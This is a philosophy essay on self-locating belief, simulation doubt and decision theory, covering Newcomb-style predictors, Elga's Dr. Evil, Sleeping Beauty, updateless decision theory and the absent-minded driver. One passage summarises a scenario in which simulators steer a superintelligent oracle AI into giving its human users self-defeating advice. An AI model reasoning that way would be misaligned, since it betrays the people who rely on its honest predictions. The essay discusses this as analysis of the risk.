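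The defence also fails when somebody consults the l-zombie. Suppose the interviewer in the warehouse example can work out what you would do without creating anyone conscious. If you would reason "I am conscious, so this is really happening and nobody is testing me" and then take a watch, she will find that out. You, a real person, will then not be hired because of a mistake that no conscious being made.

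Fallenstein's own example has much higher stakes. Omega tosses a coin that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. It tells you that the coin landed heads, and lets you choose whether it destroys humanity or creates an AI that is good for humanity. Before the toss, Omega predicted what you would choose on heads. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have created the good AI if it expected you to choose destruction, and destroyed humanity if it expected you to choose the AI. Humanity therefore has a 0.1% chance of survival if you are someone who would choose the AI, and a 99.9% chance if you would choose destruction.

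If your experience of hearing "heads" proves that the coin landed heads, you should choose the AI. But if the coin landed tails, the you who hears "heads" is an l-zombie whose answer decides everyone's fate. Fallenstein concludes that you should choose destruction, just as you should pay in counterfactual mugging. Fallenstein adds that you should be deeply sad about it, because the only conscious person who ever makes this choice lives in the world that is about to end. If humanity survives, the one who chose is an l-zombie and can't feel glad about it. So Fallenstein updates on experience when deciding what to believe and how to feel, but not when deciding what to do.

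### Can a program that nobody runs be wrong?

Some readers objected that l-zombies can't be wrong, because they never think or say anything. A calculator that nobody switches on never displays the sum of 6 and 9, even if we are sure it would get the answer right. If somebody ran an l-zombie's program, it would output "I have conscious experiences", but the agent would then no longer be an l-zombie and, on Fallenstein's assumptions, the statement would be true. To find an error, you have to compare what the program would output if somebody ran it with the facts in a world where nobody does.

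One reply is that a program has an output whether or not anyone runs it, just as pi has a googolth digit even though nobody has calculated it. This is a reasonable way to talk about programs, but it doesn't answer the objection, because an output that nobody has produced is a mathematical fact about a program, and mathematical facts don't have beliefs about themselves that could be mistaken.

If thinking is going on, somebody or something is running it.

 

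The objection therefore removes the worry about being an l-zombie, provided you can tell that thinking is going on. It doesn't remove the practical problem, because a predictor can often learn what a program would do without running it. If you know that a program turned 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200, you can guess what it would do with 10,000. You can also learn that a program would launch missiles by reading its code. Some predictions do amount to running the program, because they work out every step in order. But Omega may not need to go that far to be confident about your answer, and its decision depends on what you would answer, even if nobody ever gives that answer.

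### "Actual" as a word like "here"

David Lewis reached a similar doubt through his theory of possibility. He held that other possible worlds are as concrete as ours, with people in them who wonder whether they are actual. In *Anselm and Actuality* (1970), he argued that no evidence could show that you aren't one of these people, because their grass is just as green, their dollars buy just as much bread, and their philosophers are just as sure of being actual.

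This closely resembles eva's argument, but Lewis drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He thought we obviously know that we are actual, so the word "actual" must work in a way that makes this easy to know. He proposed that it is indexical, meaning that what it refers to depends on the context, as with "here" and "now". Anyone in any world who says "this is the actual world" refers to their own world and is right, just as anyone who says "I am here" is right.

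The rival view is that actuality is a special property that some worlds have and others lack. Lewis (1986), in *On the Plurality of Worlds*, objected that we would then be remarkably lucky that our world has it, and could never know that it does. Bricker (2006), in *Absolute Actuality and the Plurality of Worlds*, notes that the objection doesn't depend on luck, because a single non-actual person with exactly your evidence is enough to raise the problem. *Might I have been non-actual?* interprets Lewis as arguing that it is absurd even to ask how we know that we are actual, so a theory that lets the question arise must be wrong. *Shrugging off Sceptical Alternatives* explains why Lewis needn't treat brains in vats the same way. They show only that our best theory of the world might be false, which is easy to accept, whereas we seem to have a guarantee in advance that our world is actual.

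Lewis's answer doesn't help the simulated guard. Lewis's other worlds have no causal contact with ours, but the guard is running on a computer in the interviewer's own world. He can truthfully say that he is as actual as she is, but he still doesn't know whether he is in a warehouse. Similarly, a lost hiker can't find his place on a map just by knowing "I am here." You also can't work out how Omega's coin landed from "this is the actual world," because that sentence is true either way.

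Bricker agrees with Lewis that we know we are actual but, unlike Lewis, thinks actuality is a special property. He therefore has to explain how you can know you have it when someone with the same evidence lacks it. He considers saying that merely possible people are all zombies, so that your experience proves you are actual, but he rejects this as desperate. A possible world might differ from ours by one electron in a distant, lifeless galaxy, and it is hard to see why that would leave everyone in it without consciousness.

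He settles for what he calls "epistemic chauvinism". On this view, two people can have the same evidence and concepts and reason equally well, yet one knows something the other gets wrong, because only one has the right perspective. If he is right, eva's standard for arguments is too demanding. The real you could know that you are real, even though a ghost would mistakenly say the same about itself.

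Bricker also applies chauvinism to other knowledge that doesn't rest on evidence, such as that no statement is true together with its denial. But he thinks that all you can learn about yourself from your perspective alone is which fundamental kind of thing you are, such as actual or merely possible. You need evidence to know that you have won a lottery, for example. He also accepts that, in the strictest sense, he doesn't know that he isn't a brain in a vat. A conscious simulation is more like the brain in a vat than a merely possible person, since it is part of the actual world. So even a chauvinist has no special way of knowing that they aren't a simulation.

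### Which doubts reflection can answer

How much you can learn by reflection depends on which kind of hypothetical you are worried about being.

| What you might be | Can reflection rule it out? |
|---|---|
| A person in some other, non-actual world | Yes, according to both Lewis and Bricker, for different reasons |
| A program's output that nobody has computed | Yes, if you can know that any thinking is going on |
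| A sketch that claims to have experiences but has none | Only if you know of your experiences in some way that goes beyond believing in them |
| A conscious simulation with your apparent evidence | No |

The disagreement between eva and the commenter matters most in the third case. Most people will side with the commenter, and Dretske's difficulty in explaining how we know that we are conscious gives us little reason to think we don't know it. But even a sound proof that you are conscious doesn't make it safe to take a watch, because the interviewer may expect you to find the proof and then steal.

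In the last case, the simulated person has experiences too, so you can't use your own to tell whether you are real. You have to rely on what you know about the world, such as whether anyone has a reason to simulate you and the means to do it. If you are right that an interviewer met you for only forty minutes and owns no computer, she can't have run a conscious copy of you.

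## How strongly should an agent doubt, and can the doubt overturn what it already knew?

If a predictor has run one conscious simulation of you, you can't tell by reflection whether you are the simulation. The earlier calculations gave each possibility a credence of 0.5, on the grounds that nothing you know favours either. That step needs an argument, because most people think it very unlikely that they are brains in vats, even though they can't rule it out.

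The usual argument comes from Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), which holds that you should divide your credence equally among all the people in your world who, as far as you can tell, might be you.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth with a bomb. The Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never misleads anyone, sends him a message saying that it has just created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, so Dup is reading the message too. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

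If Dr. Evil thinks that he is obviously Dr. Evil and that Dup's troubles don't concern him, Dup is thinking the same. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should therefore be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr. Evil, and that he should surrender because his plans aren't worth the risk of torture.

One objection is that Dr. Evil remembers growing up as an evil mastermind. Elga replies with an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which O'Leary spends the night locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier waking, but he wouldn't remember one at 2:00 either, so he can't conclude that it is 1:00. Similarly, Dr. Evil can trust his memories about what happened to Dr. Evil, but he can't tell from them whether it happened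 to him, since he would have the same memories even if it hadn't.

The principle applies only to people in the same possible world. Without this limit, you would have to be as confident that you are a brain in a vat in some merely possible world as that you are where you seem to be. Elga calls this absurd.

### Al, the coin and the coma

So far, the argument shows at most that Dr. Evil should be unsure who he is. To argue for equal credences, Elga uses three simpler cases about a man called Al, who always knows the procedure in advance.

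In the first case, researchers duplicate Al and his surroundings while he sleeps, and the two wake in states they can't tell apart. In the second, the researchers also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, but they duplicate Al however it lands. Since the coin doesn't affect the duplication, Al should be just as confident that he is Al in the second case as in the first. Elga makes three claims about Al's credence in heads when he wakes in the second case:

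1. It should be 10%, because he has learned nothing about the coin.
2. It should still be 10% if he learns that he is Al, because the coin has nothing to do with who he is.
3. It should also be 10% if he learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and the coin landed tails.

By the second claim, being Al with tails is nine times as likely as being Al with heads. By the third, being the duplicate with tails is also nine times as likely as being Al with heads. The two tails cases are therefore equally likely, and they add up to 0.9, so each gets 0.45. Being Al with heads gets a ninth of that, and what remains goes to the last case:

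| | Heads | Tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is Al | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| He is the duplicate | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The third claim is the controversial one, and Elga defends it with another case. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but wake only Al if it lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails, leaving the other in a coma. Whoever wakes has exactly the knowledge the third claim describes. Elga says this person has learned nothing about the coin, since somebody was going to wake in this state either way. If Al trusted his memories instead, he would conclude that he was Al and that the coin had landed heads, and he would be relieved to have escaped the coma. But he would have known the night before that whoever woke would feel this relief.

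Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that this reasoning is circular. On waking, Al has lost the knowledge of who he is, and he has learned that his identity and the coin go together. Whether this affects his credence in heads depends on how likely he already thought it was that he would be Al. If that credence was *a*, his credence in heads should now be

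0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*))

For *a* = 0.9 this is 0.5, and it stays at 0.1 only if *a* = 0.5. So Elga can't say the credence stays the same without assuming the even split he wants to prove. Azhar and colleagues still think an even split is a reasonable default. In an email exchange they describe, Elga answered that the third claim could serve as an undefended premise if it was plausible on its own. Azhar and colleagues agreed that this would remove the circularity, but they don't find it plausible on its own.

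Elga's view has some appeal. In a hundred runs of the coma case, Al wakes about ten times and the duplicate about ninety, so if everyone who wakes is sure of being Al, about ninety of them are wrong. But the duplicate makes all of those errors, so this count supports Elga only if Al should judge a way of forming beliefs by how well it serves everyone in his position, not just himself.

### Equal treatment without a number

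Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty. A proposition is risky if you have good reason to give it a particular probability, as with a roulette ball landing on 18. It is uncertain if you don't, as with a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks that which of the duplicates you are is uncertain, so a credence of exactly 0.5 would draw precise guidance from ignorance.

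Weatherson represents uncertainty by a range of credences. You could treat Dr. Evil and Dup alike by giving each a range from 0.2 to 0.8, or even from 0 to 1. Al's coin is risky before he sleeps, but Weatherson thinks it becomes uncertain when he wakes in the coma case. Weatherson compares this to a horse race. Jane knows that Mack rolled a die to choose which of six horses to back, but she knows nothing about horses. Her credence that the die landed on 2 is 1/6. When she hears Mack celebrating a win, she learns that the die landed on the winning horse's number, so she becomes as unsure about the die as she is about the horse.

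Weatherson also questions the assumption that people with indistinguishable experiences have the same evidence. Some philosophers hold that your evidence depends on what you know. On this view, if you know that you have hands, you have evidence that a handless brain in a vat lacks, even if its experiences are just like yours. For Weatherson's argument, it is enough that Al is unsure whether this view is right, because then he can't be sure that his evidence is neutral.

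Equal shares also cause trouble with infinitely many duplicates, because each would have to give credence 0 to being any particular one while being certain of being one of them. *Against Self-Location* raises the more general problem that you can often divide the same possibilities in several ways, and equal shares then give different answers. For example, a predictor might run the same simulation twice to check the result. With equal shares, your credence in being simulated would be 2/3 if the two runs create two people, but 1/2 if they create only one.

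In Newcomb's problem, an agent's exact credence that it is being simulated rarely matters, because CDT favours one-boxing whenever that credence is above about 0.001. Weatherson's objection makes a practical difference only if the range of credences extends almost to zero.

### Being deceived, and being someone else

Elga uses his principle to separate two kinds of sceptical hypothesis. Under the ordinary kind, the world is very different from how you think it is, perhaps containing nothing but one deluded brain. You can reasonably give this very little credence even if your evidence doesn't rule it out. Under the self-locating kind, you may be right about what the world contains but wrong about where you are in it. The philosopher Hartry Field described a maintenance man who is dusting brains in vats when he notices that they are all running a program called "maintenance man dusts brains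 in vats". Elga thinks that if the man is confident that some of the brains are in states he can't distinguish from his own, he can't dismiss the idea that he is one of them, and that if there are many such brains, he should think he probably is.

This helps explain why the doubt about predictors seems more pressing than doubt about vats. If you know the interviewer has simulated you, you already believe a simulated guard exists, and you only have to ask whether you are him. You still have your ordinary reasons for thinking she probably hasn't simulated you if you merely can't prove that she hasn't.

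But Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* that the contrast has an odd consequence. Suppose you accept equal credences and are also sure, before looking at any evidence, that you aren't massively deceived. If people start developing a way to put brains in vats, you will have to be confident that the technology will fail or that humanity will end first, however well the work is going. In the same way, you could conclude without investigating that no predictor will ever simulate people like you.

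You could instead be biased against being one of the deceived people, for example by giving each deceived person a tenth of the weight of an undeceived one. If the predictor simulates you once, your credence in being the simulation is then 1/11. Dogramaci and colleagues find that this kind of bias can conflict with known chances. In one of their cases, a fair coin toss determines whether the next person to exist will be deceived. With the same discount and one way of dividing credence, somebody who knows that the coin hasn't been tossed yet should be 20/31 confident that it will land heads. A different way of dividing credence avoids this result.

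It is also hard to say who counts as deceived. Dogramaci and colleagues describe someone who knowingly shines a red light on a white wall. The wall looks red, but it would be strange to count this person as deceived. Similarly, a simulated participant who thinks there is an even chance of being simulated is much less deceived than one who is sure of being real. How strongly you should be biased against being the simulation may therefore depend on how confident the simulation should be that it is real, which is what you were trying to find out.

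Another option is to limit the principle. Builes defends a version of it in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, and Dogramaci and colleagues report that he prefers something like equal credences only for people who exist at the same time. Predictors usually finish their simulations before filling the boxes, so this limited version would not require you to think you are as likely to be the simulation as the real participant.

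### When you don't know how many copies there are

Even if you divide credence equally within each world, you need another rule when you don't know how many copies of you there are. Cooper and colleagues describe a 75% predictor that simulates you if a fair coin lands tails and guesses if it lands heads. They give two answers for this case because the answer depends on which rule you choose.

Under halfing, each world keeps its prior probability. You were going to face the boxes at least once either way, so finding yourself there is no evidence about the coin. Your credence in tails stays at 1/2. You split it equally between being the real participant and being the simulation, so your credence in being simulated is 1/4. Under thirding, you weight each world by the number of people in your position, which is one on heads and two on tails. You therefore have credence 1/3 in being each of the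 three, including the simulation.

You can do the same calculation for other predictors. A predictor with accuracy *R* behaves as if it simulates you with probability 2*R* − 1 and otherwise guesses. Your credence in being simulated is then *R* − 1/2 under halfing and (2*R* − 1)/(2*R*) under thirding.

| Accuracy of the predictor | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
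| 90% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The two rules never differ by more than a factor of two here, but they diverge when the predictor runs many simulations. If it runs a thousand when its coin lands tails, your credence in being simulated is just under 1/2 under halfing and about 0.998 under thirding. A thirder is therefore almost certain that a fair coin landed tails, only because more people would then be in this position.

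Halfing has its own problem with coins, which philosophers usually illustrate with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers wake Beauty on Monday if a fair coin lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, erasing her memory of Monday in between. They can wait until Monday night to toss the coin. Under halfing, when Beauty wakes, her credence is 1/2 in heads, 1/4 in tails and Monday, and 1/4 in tails and Tuesday. If the researchers then tell her that it is Monday, her credence in heads rises to 2/3, even though the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. Under thirding it becomes 1/2, as one would expect.

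Dogramaci and colleagues also show that the results of one common form of halfing depend on how many people exist outside the experiment. It first divides each world's probability among everybody in that world, then takes into account which situation you are in. With billions of other people in both worlds, the result is almost the same as under thirding. For the 75% predictor, you again get about 1/3. You get 1/4 only if you count just the people in front of the boxes.

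### Building your own duplicate

All of these rules use what you know now to work out who you might be. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, thinks they neglect what you believed before.

Suppose you build an exact duplicate of your brain in a vat. You start work on Monday, confident that you are an ordinary person. On Friday you switch the duplicate on. It has the same kinds of experiences and apparent memories as you, including memories of building a duplicate. If you both have the same evidence, and if evidence never favours one of two such people over the other, your evidence is now neutral between your being the original and your being the duplicate. Your credence that you are the brain in the vat then seems to have to rise to about 1/2. Schwarz gives four arguments that you should stay confident that you are the original.

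The first is that you shouldn't revise a belief in response to information you previously thought irrelevant to it, a principle Schwarz calls conservatism. If somebody had told you on Monday that you would have a duplicate by Friday, you wouldn't have started to doubt that you were an ordinary person. The duplicate may even be built exactly as you expected, in which case you learn nothing new on Friday.

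Second, you could predict that your beliefs would become less accurate. You would no longer be sure that you were once a child, or where you were born and went to school. Schwarz thinks it would be strange if rationality required a change that you know will make your beliefs less accurate.

The third argument uses bets. In a version where you duplicate your whole body, somebody on Monday offers you a bet that pays $1 if you ever went to school. You are sure you did, so you buy it for $0.90. By Saturday you think there is an even chance that you are the duplicate, who never went to school. The bet now seems worth about $0.50, so you sell it back for $0.60. You have lost $0.30 for certain, and the person who offered the bets didn't need to know anything that you didn't.

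You could manipulate your own beliefs by having yourself duplicated. Suppose you find a lump in your neck that could be cancer or a harmless cyst. You have someone make 100 duplicates of you, all with harmless cysts. If you then divide your credence equally among the 101 people you might be, you will be about 99% confident that you are one of the duplicates and that your lump is harmless. You could use the same method to convince yourself that your colleagues admire your intelligence. Schwarz points out that believing only what your evidence supports is meant to prevent this sort of self-deception.

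A bias against brains in vats wouldn't remove the problem. If you favour being the original by 100 to 1, you will be about 99% confident that you are the original, but you may have been more confident on Monday. Schwarz also imagines aliens who duplicate the Earth and, ten years later, turn everyone on the original Earth into a brain in a vat. If you know about this and have kept track of time, you should conclude after ten years that you are in a vat, but a bias against vats would lead you to the wrong answer.

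Someone who thinks that rationality depends only on your present state of mind could reject all four arguments. Schwarz replies that we expect rational people to hold on to information. If you watch someone put two apples in an empty box and take one out, you should believe that one is left, and that requires remembering that two went in.

### Do genuine memories settle it?

A simpler argument also reaches Schwarz's conclusion about the duplicate. You remember going to school, whereas the duplicate only seems to remember it. If genuine memories are evidence and merely apparent ones aren't, you have evidence on Friday that the duplicate lacks, and you can stay confident just by following that evidence.

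Schwarz answers with a case in which one of three chests contains a treasure, and your credence is 1/3 for each. On Monday you look in the red chest and on Tuesday in the green one. If you find the treasure, someone changes your state of mind that night to what it would have been if the chest had been empty. On Wednesday you therefore seem to remember two empty chests, wherever the treasure is.

If the treasure is in the blue chest, your memories of the red and green chests being empty are both genuine, and you should be almost certain that it is in the blue one. If it is in the red or green chest, only your memory of the other is genuine, so your evidence rules out only that other chest, and your credence in blue should be 1/2. You therefore know in advance that your credence in blue will rise from 1/3 wherever the treasure is, and somebody could exploit this with bets. You could also have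 the treasure put in the blue chest only if your lump is harmless, and then become more confident that the lump is harmless. Schwarz thinks you should ignore the apparent memories and keep your credences at 1/3.

In another of Schwarz's cases, nobody loses any memories. You and Pedro go to sleep, and a coin with a 99% chance of landing heads decides which of you a machine will split into 99 people. Heads means Pedro is split, and tails means you are. Everybody wakes in a separate room, and you notice that you aren't a Pedro. If you assume you were equally likely to be in any of the 100 rooms, you are 99 times as likely to find this on tails as on heads. That exactly cancels the coin's bias, so your credence in heads becomes 1/2. Schwarz thinks it should stay at 99%, because you went to sleep knowing the odds and have learned nothing that should change them.

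These cases show that relying on genuine memories doesn't always keep your beliefs consistent over time. But they don't count against relying on genuine memories in the duplicate brain case, where you should stay confident under both approaches.

### A copy that starts with borrowed memories

On Schwarz's view, Dr. Evil should remain confident that he is Dr. Evil. It might seem to follow that a real participant in Newcomb's problem should stay confident of being real, since the participant was real at breakfast and hearing about a simulation is no reason to stop believing that they are real.

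The simulated participant's memories come from somebody else, so it has no earlier beliefs of its own to preserve. If it follows the same rule as the original participant, it will be wrongly certain that it is real. Schwarz's argument therefore shows at most what the original should believe. It gives the original no way to check that they are the original, and it gives the simulation no sign that it is mistaken.

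It may not even apply to the original, because it assumes that the duplicate isn't a continuation of you, which Schwarz admits isn't obvious. To make this more plausible, he suggests that the builders could start with copies of Pedro's brain and alter them at random until one matched yours. But a predictor would more naturally measure your brain and calculate what happens next, so the simulation's beliefs would develop out of yours. Schwarz says that when a machine splits a person, each resulting person counts as "you" for updating, whatever the right theory of personal identity is. Scanning and simulating a person looks rather like such a split. If it is one, you have two successors, and neither can use your earlier confidence to work out which one they are.

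In *Posts on: Self Location*, Schwarz writes that halfing follows from every account he knows of how beliefs should change in such a split. He thinks halfing is the most plausible answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem if there are rules for how beliefs should change over time, and that thirding follows if there aren't. So if the predictor's scan does split you, his own approach seems to support a credence of 1/4, rather than one near zero, in being simulated by the 75% predictor.

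The arguments about accuracy and bets also consider only the original. Suppose you measure inaccuracy by the squared distance between a credence and the truth. If you and the simulation are both certain of being real, your errors are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. If you both have a credence of 0.5, the average is 0.25. Including the duplicate also changes the result of the bets. Selling the bet back for $0.60 is equivalent to paying $0.40 for a new bet that pays $1 if you never went to school. A duplicate who takes the new bet gains $0.60, so the two of you are $0.30 better off overall. Schwarz avoids this by assuming that you care only about your own money. But in Newcomb's problem, the argument for one-boxing assumes that the simulation cares about what the real participant gets.

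Dup's memories are at least accurate about Dr. Evil's life, and Elga assumes that nobody can make up memories from scratch. The imagined guard in the warehouse, however, remembers being hired, and there may never be a real guard with that memory. Equal credences apply only to people in the same world, so you can't use them to work out how likely it is that anyone got the job. For that you need to know how the interviewer chooses whom to hire.

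### Whoever makes the copies

If you divide your credence equally among copies of yourself, anyone who can make enough copies can influence what you believe. Elga noticed that Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, all in the same state of mind as him. He would torture them if they surrendered. When the message arrived, he would think he was probably one of those brains, so he would refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains that it would torture for refusing, and Dr. Evil could respond with millions. Elga calls this a "brain race", and is uncomfortable that the fate of the Earth could depend on one.

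Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, describes how simulators might steer an AI in this way. In the example, humanity has built an oracle, a superintelligent AI that honestly predicts what people will observe. Aliens are demanding territory, and the humans ask it how likely their president is to approve of the outcome in ten years if they fight, and how likely if they give in. By any normal calculation, the humans would win the war and the president would be pleased.

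But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at a moment like this takes few resources, so there may be millions of simulations for every real case, and it is probably in one. The simulators would want to influence real oracles, and the oracle guesses that their values are closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. So they would show a simulated oracle a president who is satisfied if it recommends giving in and dissatisfied if it recommends war. The oracle concludes that it is more likely to win approval by recommending giving in, so it does. If it is real, the humans lose their territory needlessly.

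Schwarz's examples require somebody to actually make the duplicates, whereas here the oracle only has to believe that somebody would. Conservatism also helps less here, because the oracle may never have had good reason to be confident that it was real. In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, Schwarz gives a different reason for confidence, arguing that simulation scenarios are less probable to begin with and that his evidence is more likely outside them. An oracle that accepted this argument might never start to suspect that it was simulated, but it would have to weigh it against its estimate of how many simulations there are.

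Some readers doubted that an oracle could work out what the simulators want, since for every simulator who wants one answer there might be another who wants the opposite. Matolcsi replied that all simulators would benefit from getting people to hand power to an AI that would find out what simulators value and serve those values. Another reader suggested building an oracle to be accurate only for its makers in the real world, so that it would ignore its accuracy in simulations. Matolcsi doesn't expect any of this to matter in practice in the medium term.

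Matolcsi's main proposal is that an agent should weight each possibility by how much depends on its decision, rather than act on probabilities alone. If the oracle's credence in being real is only 0.001, but nothing important depends on its answer in the simulations, it should advise the humans as if they were real. Making more simulations of that kind wouldn't change its advice. Matolcsi likewise wouldn't accept a $100 bet that he is in a short simulation that will end with a message of thanks in the sky. He thinks there is a decent chance that he is, but the money would be worthless if he won.

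This wouldn't make someone ignore a predictor's simulation in Newcomb's problem, where a million dollars depends on what the simulated participant does. It wouldn't help Dr. Evil either, because the duplicates would really suffer if the Force tortured them. Matolcsi accepts that simulators can influence you by offering something you value, and regards this as a fair deal. Dr. Evil surrenders for much the same reason, but a threat of torture is harder to call a fair deal.

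## Is acting on the doubt the same as refusing to update?

An oracle that follows Matolcsi's proposal still uses its updated beliefs, but weighs them by what is at stake. An agent that follows updateless decision theory goes further and chooses without updating its beliefs at all. In counterfactual mugging, this agent pays Omega. An agent that updates in the ordinary way but doubts that it is real also pays, and both calculate exactly the same figure.

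### Three answers to Omega

Omega asks you for $100 because its fair coin landed tails. On heads, it would have given you $10,000 if it predicted that you would pay on tails.

If you are certain that you are real, you will believe Omega about the coin. Paying would cost you $100 and gain you nothing, so under both CDT and EDT you refuse. As the reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* notes, both theories would have favored agreeing to pay if someone had asked you beforehand. You might even have wanted to commit yourself to paying. *Counterfactual Mugging* mentions a contract with a third party that would cost you $1,000 if you refused Omega, but you never had the chance to sign one.

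If you are updateless, you compare policies by your prior, under which paying is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing. So you pay, even if you are quite sure that the coin landed tails and that you will get nothing in return.

Now suppose that you do update and reason causally, but you know how Omega makes its prediction. If the coin lands heads, Omega runs a conscious simulation of you being told "tails", and if it lands tails, Omega asks the real you to pay. Either way, exactly one person hears "tails", so your credence that you are the simulation should be 0.5 under both halfing and thirding. If you are the simulation, paying causes Omega to give the real you $10,000. If you are real, paying costs you $100. The expected gain is again 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

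This last agent hasn't refused to update. Its credence in tails stays at 0.5 because it has learned only that it seems to hear Omega say "tails", and someone in its position would have that experience whichever way the coin fell. An agent that is certain of being real concludes from the same experience that the coin landed tails, because it treats what it hears as a report about the coin.

The doubting agent has a credence of 0.5 in heads, but it turns down a bet on heads even at good odds, as the other two agents do. Suppose you hear "tails", and a bookmaker offers a bet that pays you $300 if the coin landed heads and loses you $100 if it landed tails. The bookmaker settles only with the real you, and the real you hears "tails" only when the coin has landed tails. Accepting the bet therefore loses you $100 if you are real and changes nothing if you are the simulation. The agent's doubt matters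 when Omega asks for money only because Omega acts on what the simulation does.

Nesov's Omega never lies, which could remove the doubting agent's reason to pay. If Omega's honesty extends to the people it simulates, nobody ever hears a false "tails", and hearing it proves that you are real. But then Omega can't simulate its request when the coin lands heads, and has to predict your answer another way, perhaps by proving things about how you reason. The updateless agent pays however Omega predicts its answer, but the doubting agent then has a reason to pay only if it can identify with a prediction that involves no simulated person.

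### How an updateless agent chooses

According to *Timeline of decision theory*, Nesov published counterfactual mugging in March 2009, and Wei Dai proposed what became updateless decision theory that August. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai asks you to imagine that you are a program, S. You receive an input X, containing all your memories and sense data, and return an output Y. The world is a larger program that runs S in one or more places. If you return Y on input X, you return it everywhere the world runs S on X, including inside a predictor. So you should find all those places and choose the output that makes the whole world go the way you would most like.

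Under this rule, you should pay in counterfactual mugging even if Omega's prediction is imperfect. Paying is better if it raises the probability that Omega predicts you will pay by more than one percentage point, because 1% of $10,000 is $100.

You never set the probability of heads to zero. You can ignore any world where your output makes no difference, which is how an updateless agent can still learn from most of what it sees. But you can't ignore the world where the coin landed heads, because in that world Omega is working out what you would say if told "tails".

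Wei Dai's first version chooses an output only for the input you have received. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a version in which you start before any input arrives. You calculate the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, pick the best one, and follow it from then on. The difference matters when several copies of you see different things. Suppose Omega puts one copy in a red room and one in a green room, and rewards you only if exactly one of them presses a button. You can't tell whether to press in the red room without knowing what you would do in the green one. The second version avoids this problem because it chooses the actions for both rooms together.

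An updateless agent's choice depends heavily on its prior. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, a predictor who asks for nothing and gives you $10,000 if you would have refused to pay Omega. Let *n* be the prior probability that you are dealing with No-mega, and 1 − *n* the probability that it is Omega. Paying is the better policy when (1 − *n*) × $4,950 exceeds *n* × $10,000, or when *n* is below about 0.33. A doubting agent gets the same threshold if No-mega works by simulation, because the agent must consider that it may be in No-mega's simulation instead of Omega's.

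One reader replied that once Omega has appeared, you know you are dealing with Omega and not No-mega. Another pointed out that this reply relies on updating. The second reader seems right that an updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega just because Omega has appeared. The agent can still say that predictors who reward refusal were always much less likely than predictors who make the offer they describe, but it would need a reason to think so.

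### The absent-minded driver

A result from game theory helps explain why doubting and being updateless lead to the same answer. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) studies decisions by people who forget what they have already done. In its best-known example, a driver is on a motorway with two exits. He gets 0 if he leaves at the first, 4 if he leaves at the second, and 1 if he drives past both. The exits look the same, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

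If he has to choose in advance between always leaving and always continuing, he should continue and get 1. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks there is an even chance that it is the second one, so leaving seems worth 2. As Piccione and Rubinstein point out, he now wants to change his plan even though he has learned nothing and wants the same things as before. If he then infers that he would already have left at the first exit, he has to conclude that this is the first exit and he should continue after all.

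Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the driver has different things to consider when planning and when acting, but that this is not inconsistent. A calculation supports this if the driver can choose at random. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, his plan is worth 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*², which is highest when *p* is 2/3. He then always reaches the first exit, and reaches the second two times out of three. Under thirding, his credence is 3/5 that he is at the first exit and 2/5 that he is at the second.

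The driver controls only what he does at the exit in front of him. Leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. If this is the first exit, continuing is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, because he will continue at the second exit with probability 2/3. If this is the second exit, continuing is worth 1. Continuing now is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, the same as leaving, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

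This holds in general when everything that depends on your choice is an exact copy of you. Cooper and colleagues credit Piccione and Rubinstein with proving that CDT combined with thirding then permits every ex ante optimal policy. CDT with thirding permits a policy if, when you expect to follow that policy, no other act would have better expected effects. Thirding weights each situation by how many times you can expect to be in it. With those weights, the total effect of changing your act in each situation is proportional to the rate at which the policy's value changes when you alter it slightly. No slight alteration can improve an optimal policy, so no single act can look better than following it.

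A causal reasoner can go wrong here by halfing instead of thirding. Suppose the reward is only $60 and Omega runs its simulation before tossing the coin, so that the simulated you hears "tails" however the coin lands, while the real you hears it only if the coin lands tails. Paying is then a bad policy, losing $20 on average. With thirding, a causal reasoner has a credence of 1/3 in being the real you, 1/3 in being the simulation when the coin lands tails, and 1/3 in being the simulation when it lands heads. Paying is then worth 1/3 × $60 − 1/3 × $100, a loss of about $13. With halfing, the credence in being the simulation when the coin lands heads is 1/2 and the credence in being real is 1/4, so paying seems to gain 1/2 × $60 − 1/4 × $100, or $5. EDT gets the right answer with halfing, because an evidential reasoner expects every copy to make the same choice, and so weighs a 1/2 chance of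 gaining $60 against a 1/2 chance of losing $100.

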